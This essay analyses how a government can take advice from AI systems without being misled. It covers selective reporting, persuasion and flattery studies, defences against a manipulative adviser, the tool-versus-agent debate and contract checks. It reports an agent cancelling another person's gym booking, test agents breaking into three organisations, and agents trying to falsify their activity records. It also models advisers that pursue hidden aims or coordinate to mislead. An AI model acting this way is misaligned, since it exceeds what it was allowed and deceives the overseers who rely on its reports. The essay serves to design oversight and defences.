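Suppose 30% of proposals are good, and a ministry adopts any proposal it believes is more likely good than bad. Its adviser has five true findings about each proposal, and each finding is independently favourable with a probability of 80% if the proposal is good and 30% if it is bad. The adviser reports one of them. If it picked at random, a favourable finding would raise the chance that the proposal is good from 30% to 53%. If the adviser instead reports a favourable finding whenever it has one, it will do so for nearly every good proposal and 83% of the bad ones. A ministry that assumes the finding was picked at random will then adopt 88%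 of all proposals, and two-thirds of those will be bad. It will be right only 42% of the time, compared with 70% if it had rejected every proposal without asking the adviser. If it understood how the finding was selected, it would put the chance at 34% and reject the proposal.

### What each output format leaves open

Selecting facts is one of several ways an adviser can steer a reader, and the output format determines which ways it can use. A fixed form is a template that ordinary code enforces. For the licensing rule, it might require a probability for each outcome the ministry has defined, answers to a standard list of questions, and a source for every claim.

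| Route | Free text | Bare probability | Fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which facts to mention | Open | No facts, but the number can merge different cases | Limited by the list of questions |
| Order and framing | Open | Closed, except for the wording of the question | Mostly closed |
| Stated confidence | Vague words that nobody can score | Scorable, but can be deliberately coarse | Scorable, but can be deliberately coarse |
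| Suggesting the next question | Open | Closed | Closed unless the form has a space for it |
| Agreeing with the user's hopes | Open in both content and tone | Open in the number | Open in the numbers and answers |
| Developer's control of the data or starting weights | Open | Open | Open, but sources allow some checking |

Framing can change a reader's impression without changing any fact. If a licensing rule cuts a country's risk of a serious incident from 35% to 17.5%, an adviser can write that the rule halves the risk, that it raises the chance of avoiding an incident from 65% to 82.5%, or that about six countries would have to adopt it to prevent one incident. All three statements are true, but the first makes the rule sound much more impressive than the last.

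An adviser can mislead through the questions it suggests, which are easy to overlook because they seem helpful. A text adviser might end every answer by offering to estimate how many jobs licensing would eliminate, but never offer to estimate the damage from an incident. After a dozen conversations, the minister would know much more about the job losses than about the possible damage. Each answer could be accurate, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

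Ordinary code can prevent some of the flattery by deleting the minister's opinions from the question before it reaches the model. No output format can stop a developer from skewing the forecast by slanting the training data, but listing sources in a fixed form at least gives outsiders something to check, which a bare probability does not.

An adviser that gives only a probability therefore has the fewest ways to mislead, but it hides its reasoning. It cannot mislead the minister with a one-sided argument, but she cannot notice that the probability rests on an outdated report about one company. The probability can also still be self-fulfilling, as the oracle's forecasts were, however little information it contains.

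### Misleading with and without an aim

An adviser manipulates in the full sense when it picks its statements because of what they will make the minister do. Many misleading answers have simpler causes, such as one-sided published evidence or flattery learned in training, and the model may have no preference about licensing.

Steering can also come from the part of a system that selects answers, even if that part writes none of them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed models to argue for political positions. The model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the user's mind the most. For open models, this selection step raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims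 by 2.2 points, though the researchers had not asked for inaccuracy. Telling one model to make things up made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive, so the researchers think the errors are probably a by-product of whatever makes the models persuasive.

A ministry could build the same selection step by accident. If its software drafted several memos and showed the minister the one most like those she had approved before, it would favour memos she was likely to approve, whether or not they were right. Inspectors could find this step by reading the scaffold.

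An adviser with an aim is harder to correct than one with a consistent bias, because it can adapt. If a model always understates the risk of incidents by about the same amount, the ministry can measure the error and correct for it. An adviser trying to prevent licensing can find another way to mislead once the ministry corrects the first. The ministry can test for an aim by asking the same question about a decision that somebody has already made. A simple bias should remain when nothing depends on the answer, while a slant that serves an aim may disappear. An adviser that can tell the test from a live question could keep its slant in both, so passing the test is only weak evidence that it has no aim.

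### What happens when AI is told to persuade

The best measurements of AI persuasion come from systems that researchers instructed to persuade, so they show how persuasive an adviser could be if it tried, rather than how persuasive an ordinary adviser is.

In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a position before and after. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence shifted views more than any other instruction, including ones to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. The average shift was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the models information about the user added only about 0.4 points, which is mildly reassuring for a minister who worries that an adviser will exploit what it knows about her.

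The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to fill its arguments with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate.

A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The selection step made even the smallest models strong persuaders. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with GPT-4o, so a small distilled adviser could still be persuasive.

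*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants discussed UK policy or a charity by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public.

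The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their own past conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero when it had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without this limit, its replies had averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters before coaching. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

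Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners were poor judges of accuracy, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt the partner had lied or made things up.

The AI also had a large effect on behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

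These results may not carry over fully to government ministers. The participants were online volunteers who talked to strangers for about 14 minutes, whereas a minister has officials to check claims and opponents to contest them. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could survey again 5 to 10 months later, but a minister could sign an order well before then.

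### Flattery and ordinary advice

The evidence is more mixed for advisers that aren't instructed to persuade, which will be most of them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews several studies of flattery. In one, Fanous and colleagues found that models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, and that in 14.7% they switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. In another, Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with a flattering model made people's opinions more extreme and more certain and raised their view of their own intelligence, and that participants rated the flattering answers as better.

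*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a flattering model's competence and integrity more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A ministry that judged its advisers by how much officials liked them would therefore tend to keep those that flattered them.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 decisions from economics and the social sciences, with more encouraging results. The model flattered users and offered more arguments for whatever they were already inclined to do. Even so, its advice on average moved people away from their first leanings, which the vast majority of surveyed experts had not predicted. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect, but participants did not prefer the more sycophantic model, unlike those in the other experiments.

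The topics of the conversations may explain much of the disagreement. When a decision depends on facts, a flattering adviser still tells the user some facts they did not know, and these can outweigh the flattery. This is less likely when the conversation is about political opinions or the user's opinion of themselves. Advice on AI licensing probably falls in between, because some of it concerns facts about companies and much of it is guesswork about the future. A minister's first leaning may also be correct, so moving away from it does not always mean moving towards the right answer.

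Carelessness seems less dangerous than either persuasion or flattery. In the forecasting trial described earlier, people improved even with an assistant whose instructions made it overconfident. None of these experiments tested the case that matters most here, an adviser that has its own aim, tells only the truth and answers a government's questions.

### Testing the defences

#### Fixed forms and short answers

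The experiments support limits on length. Cutting the AI's speed and message length reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points, and a short written message persuaded less than a conversation. But people who talked to the slower AI rated their learning about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Neither persuasion study tested answers given as a bare probability or in a fixed form, so the case for those rests on theory.

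If the form asks for the strongest point on each side, the adviser decides which points those are. In the example with five findings, 83% of bad proposals and 67% of good ones have at least one favourable and one unfavourable finding, so a report with one of each gives the ministry very little information about whether the proposal is good. If the form requires all five findings, the ministry can adopt proposals only when at least four findings are favourable. It will then adopt 24% of proposals, 91% of which will be good, and 90% of its decisions will be right. The ministry should write the list of questions itself and use the same list for every proposal.

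A list of questions written in advance cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of. For a new subject such as frontier AI, the ministry would have to allow some free-text answers, and an adviser with an aim would use them to pursue it.

#### Several advisers

Consulting two advisers helps if their mistakes are independent. Suppose 30% of proposals are good, and each adviser favours every good proposal and 3/7 of the bad ones, independently of the other. Both will then favour only about 18% of the bad proposals, and a proposal they both favour has a 70% chance of being good. If the two are copies of the same model, they will favour the same bad proposals, and the chance is 50%, the same as with one adviser.

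Independent advisers can still mislead the ministry if they know its decision rule and share a goal. If each reported favourably on 65% of the bad proposals instead of 43%, both would favour about 3/7 of them, and the ministry would again adopt 60 out of 100. They could do this without communicating. Advisers with opposite interests are more useful, because each has a reason to report the facts the other leaves out. On AI licensing, the ministry might pair a system from a company that wants the licensing rule with one from a company that opposes it.

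#### Second opinions

A minister could check the official adviser's answer with the AI assistant on her phone. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses what happens if the official adviser expects this. In its model, the adviser wants the user's final estimate to match a target, and the user averages the advice with her own opinion. The adviser can predict the personal AI's answer because anybody can ask it the same question.

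Suppose the minister expects licensing to delay products by 6 months, and the adviser wants her to believe 12. If she averages her own estimate with the adviser's, the adviser has to say 18. If she also always consults a personal AI that says 6, and averages all three estimates, the adviser has to say 24. The second opinion doesn't protect her, because the adviser can predict it and exaggerate more to offset it.

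The adviser steers her less accurately when it is unsure whether she will consult the personal AI. If the chance is one half, its best answer is about 19.8 months. Her estimate is then 12.9 months if she does not consult the personal AI and 10.6 if she does, so the adviser misses its target either way. In the model, this miss is zero if she never or always consults it and largest somewhere in between. Any part of the second opinion that the adviser cannot predict adds to the miss. A ministry could use this by picking the second adviser at random from several, after the first has answered, and keeping the choice secret.

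The model assumes that the user does not suspect the adviser of exaggerating. The adviser's target can also be the truth, in which case it corrects a known error in the personal AI. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version of this correction in a forecasting game with 69 participants, and it lowered their average error. Participants who saw advice from two AI systems gave their own first judgement about a third of the weight. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some participants never tried and others tried and failed. Busy officials will often not read a second opinion that they must fetch for themselves.

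#### Limits on how far a report can move a decision

The ministry could also decide in advance how much influence any single report may have. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) assume that the adviser tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise sends whatever message would hurt the decision-maker most. They show that the decision-maker should take reports at face value within a range they call the trust region, and treat any report outside it as if it were at the region's edge.

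For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a serious incident will happen, the trust region is an interval around the decision-maker's starting estimate. If the adviser is no more than 50% likely to be truthful, the interval has zero width and the decision-maker should ignore the advice. Above 50%, the interval widens as trust grows.

Suppose the ministry sets its AI inspection budget on a sliding scale. It initially puts the chance of an incident at 50%, considers every probability equally likely to be the adviser's honest estimate, and measures its loss by squared error. Solving Dworczak and Smolin's equations for this case gives the limits below.

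| Chance that the adviser is truthful | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the ministry is 90% sure that the adviser is honest and the adviser puts the risk at 95%, the ministry should budget as if the adviser had said 76%. It would then also discount an urgent warning from an honest adviser.

The rule is much cruder when the ministry has only two options, such as adopting or rejecting a proposal. Dworczak and Smolin show that the ministry should then either follow the adviser completely or ignore it. If 30% of proposals are good, rejecting everything is right 70% of the time. So if a truthful adviser always knows which proposals are good and a dishonest one always gives the wrong answer, the ministry should follow the advice only if it is more than 70% sure that the adviser is truthful. If a dishonest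 adviser would instead recommend every proposal, the threshold falls to 57%.

A ministry can soften the all-or-nothing result by turning a yes-or-no question into one of degree. For example, it could ask how large a training run should be before it needs a licence, rather than whether to license frontier AI, and limit how far one report can move that threshold. A ministry can also need less trust in its adviser when a question has many possible answers. If a truthful adviser would know which of ten equally likely developers is planning to leave, its answer can be useful even if the chance that it is truthful is only slightly above 10%, because a dishonest adviser has nine wrong names to choose from.

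All of these rules require a figure for the probability that the adviser is truthful, and nobody knows how to measure it for a current AI system. A ministry could pick a low figure to be safe, but at 50% or below, the adviser's answer to any yes-or-no question becomes worthless to it. The trust region also applies only to the answer, so it does not protect a ministry whose adviser drew up the list of options or suggested the question.

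## How much usefulness is lost, and do the restrictions last?

A ministry that limits its AI adviser to short answers on a fixed list of questions gives up some of the adviser's help. Writers on AI have argued since 2011 about how much is lost and whether anyone would accept the loss for long.

### The argument over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool, in his sense, calculates which action would most increase some quantity, then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. His example of a tool, reproduced in the forum thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which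 scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to change the settings or ignore it. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky expected them to manage it with a very capable AI too. He argued that a program that only displays its results has no motive to trick anyone, and that it might be useful enough to help people work out how to make agents safe.

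Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that showing people the best plan is easy to describe in English but hard to turn into a program. Google Maps has a destination and a list of roads, but an adviser on AI licensing would have to invent the options. It could never score them all, so its advice would depend on which ones its search reached. Explaining the advice is also hard. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can follow. If programmers told the system to choose whichever explanation led users to a good outcome, it might pick a false one that worked. Yudkowsky allowed that a planning oracle could be the best design, but thought building a safe one would take much the same skills as building a safe agent.

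The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if tool AIs are safer, people will abandon them because agents perform better and learn better.

A tool has to wait for a person. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to act, better software can never make the firm more than twice as fast. People also stop contributing much. In chess contests between teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. According to Gwern, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games from about 2007.

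His argument about learning starts from the fact that an agent can do whatever a tool does, since it can always choose only to answer, and can also choose what to read next, how long to calculate and which data to collect. Suppose a licensing rule would make companies leave the country if their training runs exceeded a certain size. A survey with questions fixed in advance needs about a thousand, evenly spaced, to locate that size to within a thousandth of the range. An adviser that picks each question after seeing the last answer needs only ten, because it can halve the remaining range each time.

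Gwern's reasoning shows that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, but not that the agent would use its extra abilities for the person consulting it, which a ministry needs to know. He also admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, and he links to a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency.

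### Which predictions have held

Gwern's prediction about use has held up best. *AI Safety*, which Bengio wrote with Qinghua Lu of the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a general move from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and decide how to reach it. Karnofsky's picture fits the chatbots much better than the agents.

His distinction still matters. Lu and Bengio retell an ABC News report about an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this weakness by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man immediately asked it to undo the change, but it could not. A tool would have shown him what was possible, and he could have refused.

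Evidence is mixed on how much learning from fixed data limits a tool. Gwern described a tool as stuck with its best guess from a fixed set of data. But Bengio said in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, works better than reinforcement learning. Gwern also remarked on how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate agents. That counts against his claim that prediction from fixed data will not go far, but it supports his suspicion that tools easily turn into agents.

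Gwern also defines action very broadly, to include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Today's leading language models all rely on attention, so a forecaster built on one keeps it even if the forecaster is allowed to return only a single number. A restricted adviser loses actions outside the network, such as searching for documents, running experiments and carrying out plans, but ordinary code can supply some of these. The program that halves the range in the survey example would be a few lines long and would need no goals.

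How far Yudkowsky's point about explanations applies now depends on the subject. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, mentions an AI system that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Many were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, so readers can accept such a proof without trusting the system that wrote it. There is no similar way to check a claim that licensing would halve the risk of an incident.

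### What has been measured

Most of the evidence on how much usefulness restrictions remove comes from forecasting and concerns access to information. Chandak and colleagues' models forecast better when the researchers gave them a few news extracts, so the gain did not require a model that could browse the web.

Combining several forecasts of the same question also helps, and it takes only simple arithmetic, so no model needs any freedom to act. Small combinations of Metaculus's best bots beat the best single bot. These results don't show how much more a model would gain if it could plan its own research over many steps. The best bots differ from weaker ones in their models and prompts as well as their tools, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of that planning.

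There is even less evidence on recommendations. Schoenegger and colleagues measured whether an assistant improved people's forecasts, but did not test whether a recommendation would have led to better decisions than a probability alone. The licensing example suggests that losing an adviser's recommendations would matter less than losing its ideas for other options. A minister who has the forecasts and knows how much delay she would accept can work out the rule's net value herself, so a recommendation would save her only a minute. But if nobody suggests the register of large training runs, which is worth 6 months to her compared with 4.5 for licensing, she loses a quarter of the available benefit.

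LawZero plans to retrain existing models for honesty and check that they keep their abilities, but a loss of ability is hard to measure. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the open models his team had tried lose points on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. A lower score after LawZero's training could therefore mean that the model had lost ability, or only that it had lost the advantage of being trained for the test.

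### What each design can still do

| Job | Forecaster | Oracle | Scientist AI | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the situation | No | Yes, if it may write text | Yes, as statements with probabilities | Within its field |
| Forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design | Mainly short factual questions |
| Propose options | No | Yes, if it may write text | Only if the scaffold asks for them | Ones like its training cases |
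| Compare options | Only their predicted effects | Yes | Only their predicted effects | Within its field |
| Recommend one | No | Yes, but it must assume some values | Only if the scaffold adds a goal | Yes, with values learned from its teacher |

An oracle that writes free text can still do every part of an adviser's job, but it also has the most ways to mislead. A forecaster can do the least, though officials already do much of what it can't, such as describing the situation and making the final choice. The serious loss is that it can't propose options.

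A ministry could fill that gap by collecting options from officials, opponents of the rule and an unrestricted AI system, then asking the restricted forecaster about each one. Adding options can lead to a worse choice, even though it never makes the best option on the list worse, because the ministry will pick whichever option looks best, and the forecaster may have overrated it.

Suppose the register is worth 6 months and the forecaster estimates this correctly. The other options are worth nothing, but the forecaster's estimates of them have independent errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 months. The chance that at least one worthless option looks better than the register is about 1% with ten such options and about 74% with a thousand. A system able to target the forecaster's weak spots could make a worthless option look better than the register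 with a single proposal. The ministry should therefore keep the list short and have people examine any option that looks surprisingly good.

### How a restriction wears away

#### Through the people who use it

Karnofsky sketched his tool as a short program that runs through the possible actions, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. Changing the last line to carry out that action would turn the tool into an agent.

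*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives a general mathematical definition of an "agentic machine", which has a set of possible states S and two rules. The prompt function p turns the current state s into a prompt p(s), and the model returns a reply c. The harness function h takes the state and the reply and returns either a new state, h(s, c), or a signal to stop. Both rules are deterministic code, and the model only answers prompts. A model whose developer only lets it answer questions can therefore drive an agent if someone else writes the loop.

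An official can also create the loop herself by asking for the best first step towards an international agreement on licensing, taking it, reporting what happened and asking for the next. If the adviser offers five choices each time and she does this 20 times, she will have seen 100 choices, while the number of possible paths is about 95 trillion. She will have approved every step without comparing the whole path with any other.

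Approval can become a formality. Gwern compares this to drivers who follow their navigation system until they can no longer correct it. A ministry could watch for this by recording how often officials overrule the adviser on routine questions. If the adviser is wrong 10% of the time and officials catch half of its errors, they should overrule it about 10 times in 200 questions. If they never overrule it in those 200, they have almost certainly stopped checking, because the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 28,000.

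#### Through the software around the model

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle agentic if it can control its own work or access an environment, such as files, databases or the web. Controlling its own work means breaking a goal into parts, asking intermediate questions, revising its plan and deciding when to stop. FutureSearch's forecaster, which uses subagents and web searches, appears to do both. The user sees only a response whether or not the oracle is agentic, so a ministry could not tell from the number it received whether its forecaster had become an agent.

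Each addition is easy to justify on its own. Search keeps forecasts up to date, and memory saves officials from explaining the same background every week. But memory also lets one answer influence the next. Genewein and colleagues treat a question-answering machine in this kind of continuing contact with the world as an agent whose actions are its text outputs, although it has less control over the world than other agents. Even if its only goal were to minimise its future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable and to get users to ask easier questions.

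A forecaster that knows only the odds gets a Brier score about five times better on events with a 5% chance than on coin flips, so an oracle could improve its score a lot if it got easier questions. If its answers led officials to ask less about close decisions and more about remote possibilities, its score would improve but it would become less useful.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had already acknowledged that an oracle can count as an agent that acts through its users. But it counts as one in this sense only because its words have effects. Whether it chooses its words for those effects depends on its training, and a forecaster whose training never rewards future accuracy lacks the incentive that Genewein and colleagues describe.

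#### Through competition

Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to favour autonomy, because human feedback is slow and expensive, and they think the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. They also cite an argument by their co-author Allan Dafoe that rivalry between states favours whoever adopts technologies that increase power, regardless of the effect on human welfare.

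The pressure on a ministry varies with the decision. In a trade negotiation, a rival's better adviser can cost the country money. With a domestic licensing rule, the more immediate rivals are the companies it covers, which could use agents to search the draft for loopholes. The ministry may well want an agent to do the same search, and the risk would be small because officials can check each reported loophole by reading the draft. Its restricted adviser could still advise on whether to have the rule at all.

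### An agent built on a predictor without goals

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that his earlier presentations had focused too much on predictors as safe oracles, while the world was demanding and building agents with goals. In response to that demand, his organization, LawZero, plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail around other developers' agents and later as the basis for its own agent.

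As a guardrail, the Predictor estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the scaffold blocks the action if it exceeds a threshold. To build an agent, the scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability that each possible action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose one. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue from the theory of universal AI that adding explicit planning to a sufficiently general predictor yields a general agent. They leave open how closely today's scaffolds match that ideal.

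The new agent faces the problem of the thousand worthless options, because a planner that searches for highly rated actions will also find actions that the Predictor rates wrongly. Bengio compares this to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. He calls the case hopeless if somebody trains the planner separately to defeat the guardrail. He proposes training both as a single network, so that developers can avoid optimising plans where the guardrail is unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the system could reject an action when that estimate was low.

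In *AI Safety*, an external scaffold holds the goal and plans and proposes actions, so the claim that the system as a whole has no goals and few ways to act no longer holds. Part of the original safety claim is still true, because the Predictor's training gives it no reward for the effects of its estimates. People could also read the goal in the scaffold and change it, whereas an ordinary agent may have picked up goals in reinforcement learning that nobody wrote down.

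The mathematical guarantee also covers less than a ministry would want. Bengio says it protects against harmful goals that a network with random settings could reach only by incredible luck, but an adviser can do serious harm without doing anything difficult. For example, a random network would answer a yes-or-no question about licensing wrongly about half the time. The formal paper does not cover agents built on the Predictor.

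Money is another difficulty. Bengio thinks that a guardrail might need less computing power than the agent it watches, but that his own agent would need about as much as the leading models and cost billions of dollars. LawZero hopes that small demonstrations will persuade companies or governments to pay. Bengio also expects the design to reason better than current models. Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted this because companies would already be investing in the design if it were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too absorbed in competing to consider a different approach. Wiblin also reports that critics worry the system will arrive too late to matter. Most of the money LawZero needs will probably come from people who want the agent, which is a further concern for a ministry that wants only the Predictor.

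#### Does an adviser that cannot experiment know less?

Wiblin also raised an old worry about oracles, that they will be less intelligent because they cannot act in order to learn. Bengio replied that making the best prediction from the information available is a separate problem from deciding which new information to collect. A good predictor can help with the second problem by estimating each possible experiment's information gain, which is how much its result is expected to reduce uncertainty.

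Suppose the ministry thinks high and low danger from AI are equally likely, and could commission one of two inquiries. An inquiry that reports the danger correctly 90% of the time would provide 0.53 bits of information, about 18 times as much as the 0.03 bits from one that is right 60% of the time. The Predictor could supply the estimates, and officials could run the inquiry and include the result in their next question. This recovers much of what Gwern's agent gains by choosing its own data, but at the speed of a government inquiry.

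Wiblin also doubted whether the system would have practical skills. A year or two earlier, models that knew a great deal of science had struggled to use a web page. Bengio answered that the system could learn from recorded attempts by other agents. An adviser on licensing needs this skill less than an agent does, since somebody else will do the filing.

### When a slower adviser is good enough

Gwern's argument about speed is weakest for decisions delayed mainly by steps that an agent wouldn't speed up. If consultation, drafting and a vote take 12 months of a 14-month licensing decision, an agent that did the rest instantly would save only a seventh of the time. Gwern accepts that legal rules and the fear of very bad outcomes can slow the adoption of agents.

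The choice also depends on how much damage an adviser with aims of its own would do. Suppose a restricted adviser leads the ministry to the right decision 80% of the time. An unrestricted one does so 90% of the time, unless it has aims of its own, in which case it always leads the ministry to the wrong decision. If all wrong decisions are equally bad, the unrestricted adviser is better when the chance that it has such aims is below about 11%. If a decision that serves the adviser's aims does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the limit falls to about 1%. This comparison slightly favours the restricted adviser, because it assumes that the restrictions stop that adviser from serving any aims of its own.

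Nobody can currently show that a powerful model's chance of having its own aims is below 1%. For most government work this hardly matters, because the damage a bad adviser could do is limited and the adviser has no plausible stake in the result. A ministry could therefore use agents for routine analysis and keep the restricted adviser for the few decisions that are hard to reverse or that concern AI itself. Competition would still push the ministry to use agents more widely, but a rule covering five decisions a year is easier to defend than one covering all of its work.

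A restricted adviser that needs officials to write its questions works badly in an emergency because it is slow. If a company's AI agents escaped during a test, for example, the ministry might have only hours to respond. The ministry could prepare for likely emergencies by asking about them in advance and updating the answers every few months, but it could not prepare this way for an emergency that nobody had imagined.

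### What a government could specify and check

A contract that asks for a "non-agentic" adviser would guarantee very little, because sellers can define the word as they like. A buyer could be more precise by ruling out the two abilities in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*. Based on the agentic-machine model, the buyer could also demand the parts of the software that matter, which are the stored state and the two rules that use it.

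| What to specify | How to check it |
|---|---|
| No outside access except to a fixed collection of documents | Try to reach other systems from the adviser's own machine |
| Ordinary code that sets the order and number of model calls | Read the code and rerun it on old questions |
| No memory from one question to the next | Ask the same question many times, with and without others before it |
| Records that the adviser cannot alter | Compare them with those of a separate monitor |
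| No training on the effects of released answers | Inspect the developer's training records |
| New approval for every added ability | Compare the installed version with the approved one |

Recent incidents show why the ministry should test each item itself. *AI Safety* describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's agents were told they had no internet access, although a configuration error had left the machines connected. The agents gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In the OpenAI incident, about 7% of the agents investigators examined had tried out, on a small scale, a way to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. Lu and Bengio suggest a monitor that receives copies of everything through a one-way channel and reports to people by a separate route, so the system cannot write to the monitor's records.

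They also point out that adding a scaffold to a model that has passed inspection creates a new system, which needs its own inspection. If the ministry's contractor later connects the approved forecaster to a program that drafts regulations from its answers, the earlier approval provides little information about the combined system.

The training requirement is the hardest to check, because running the finished adviser does not reveal what its developer rewarded during training. The ministry would need the developer's records and people who could understand them, and it would still have to trust that the records were complete. With a small model, the ministry could ask for enough data and code to repeat the last stage of training itself, but this would be far too expensive with a large one.

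Bengio says that society should decide how much risk of each kind of harm a guardrail may let through, so a minister should set and publish the threshold instead of accepting the seller's default. The rules also have to cover the people who use the adviser. An official could bypass the contract's restrictions by pasting the adviser's forecast into an ordinary chatbot and asking what to do, and inspecting the adviser would not reveal this.
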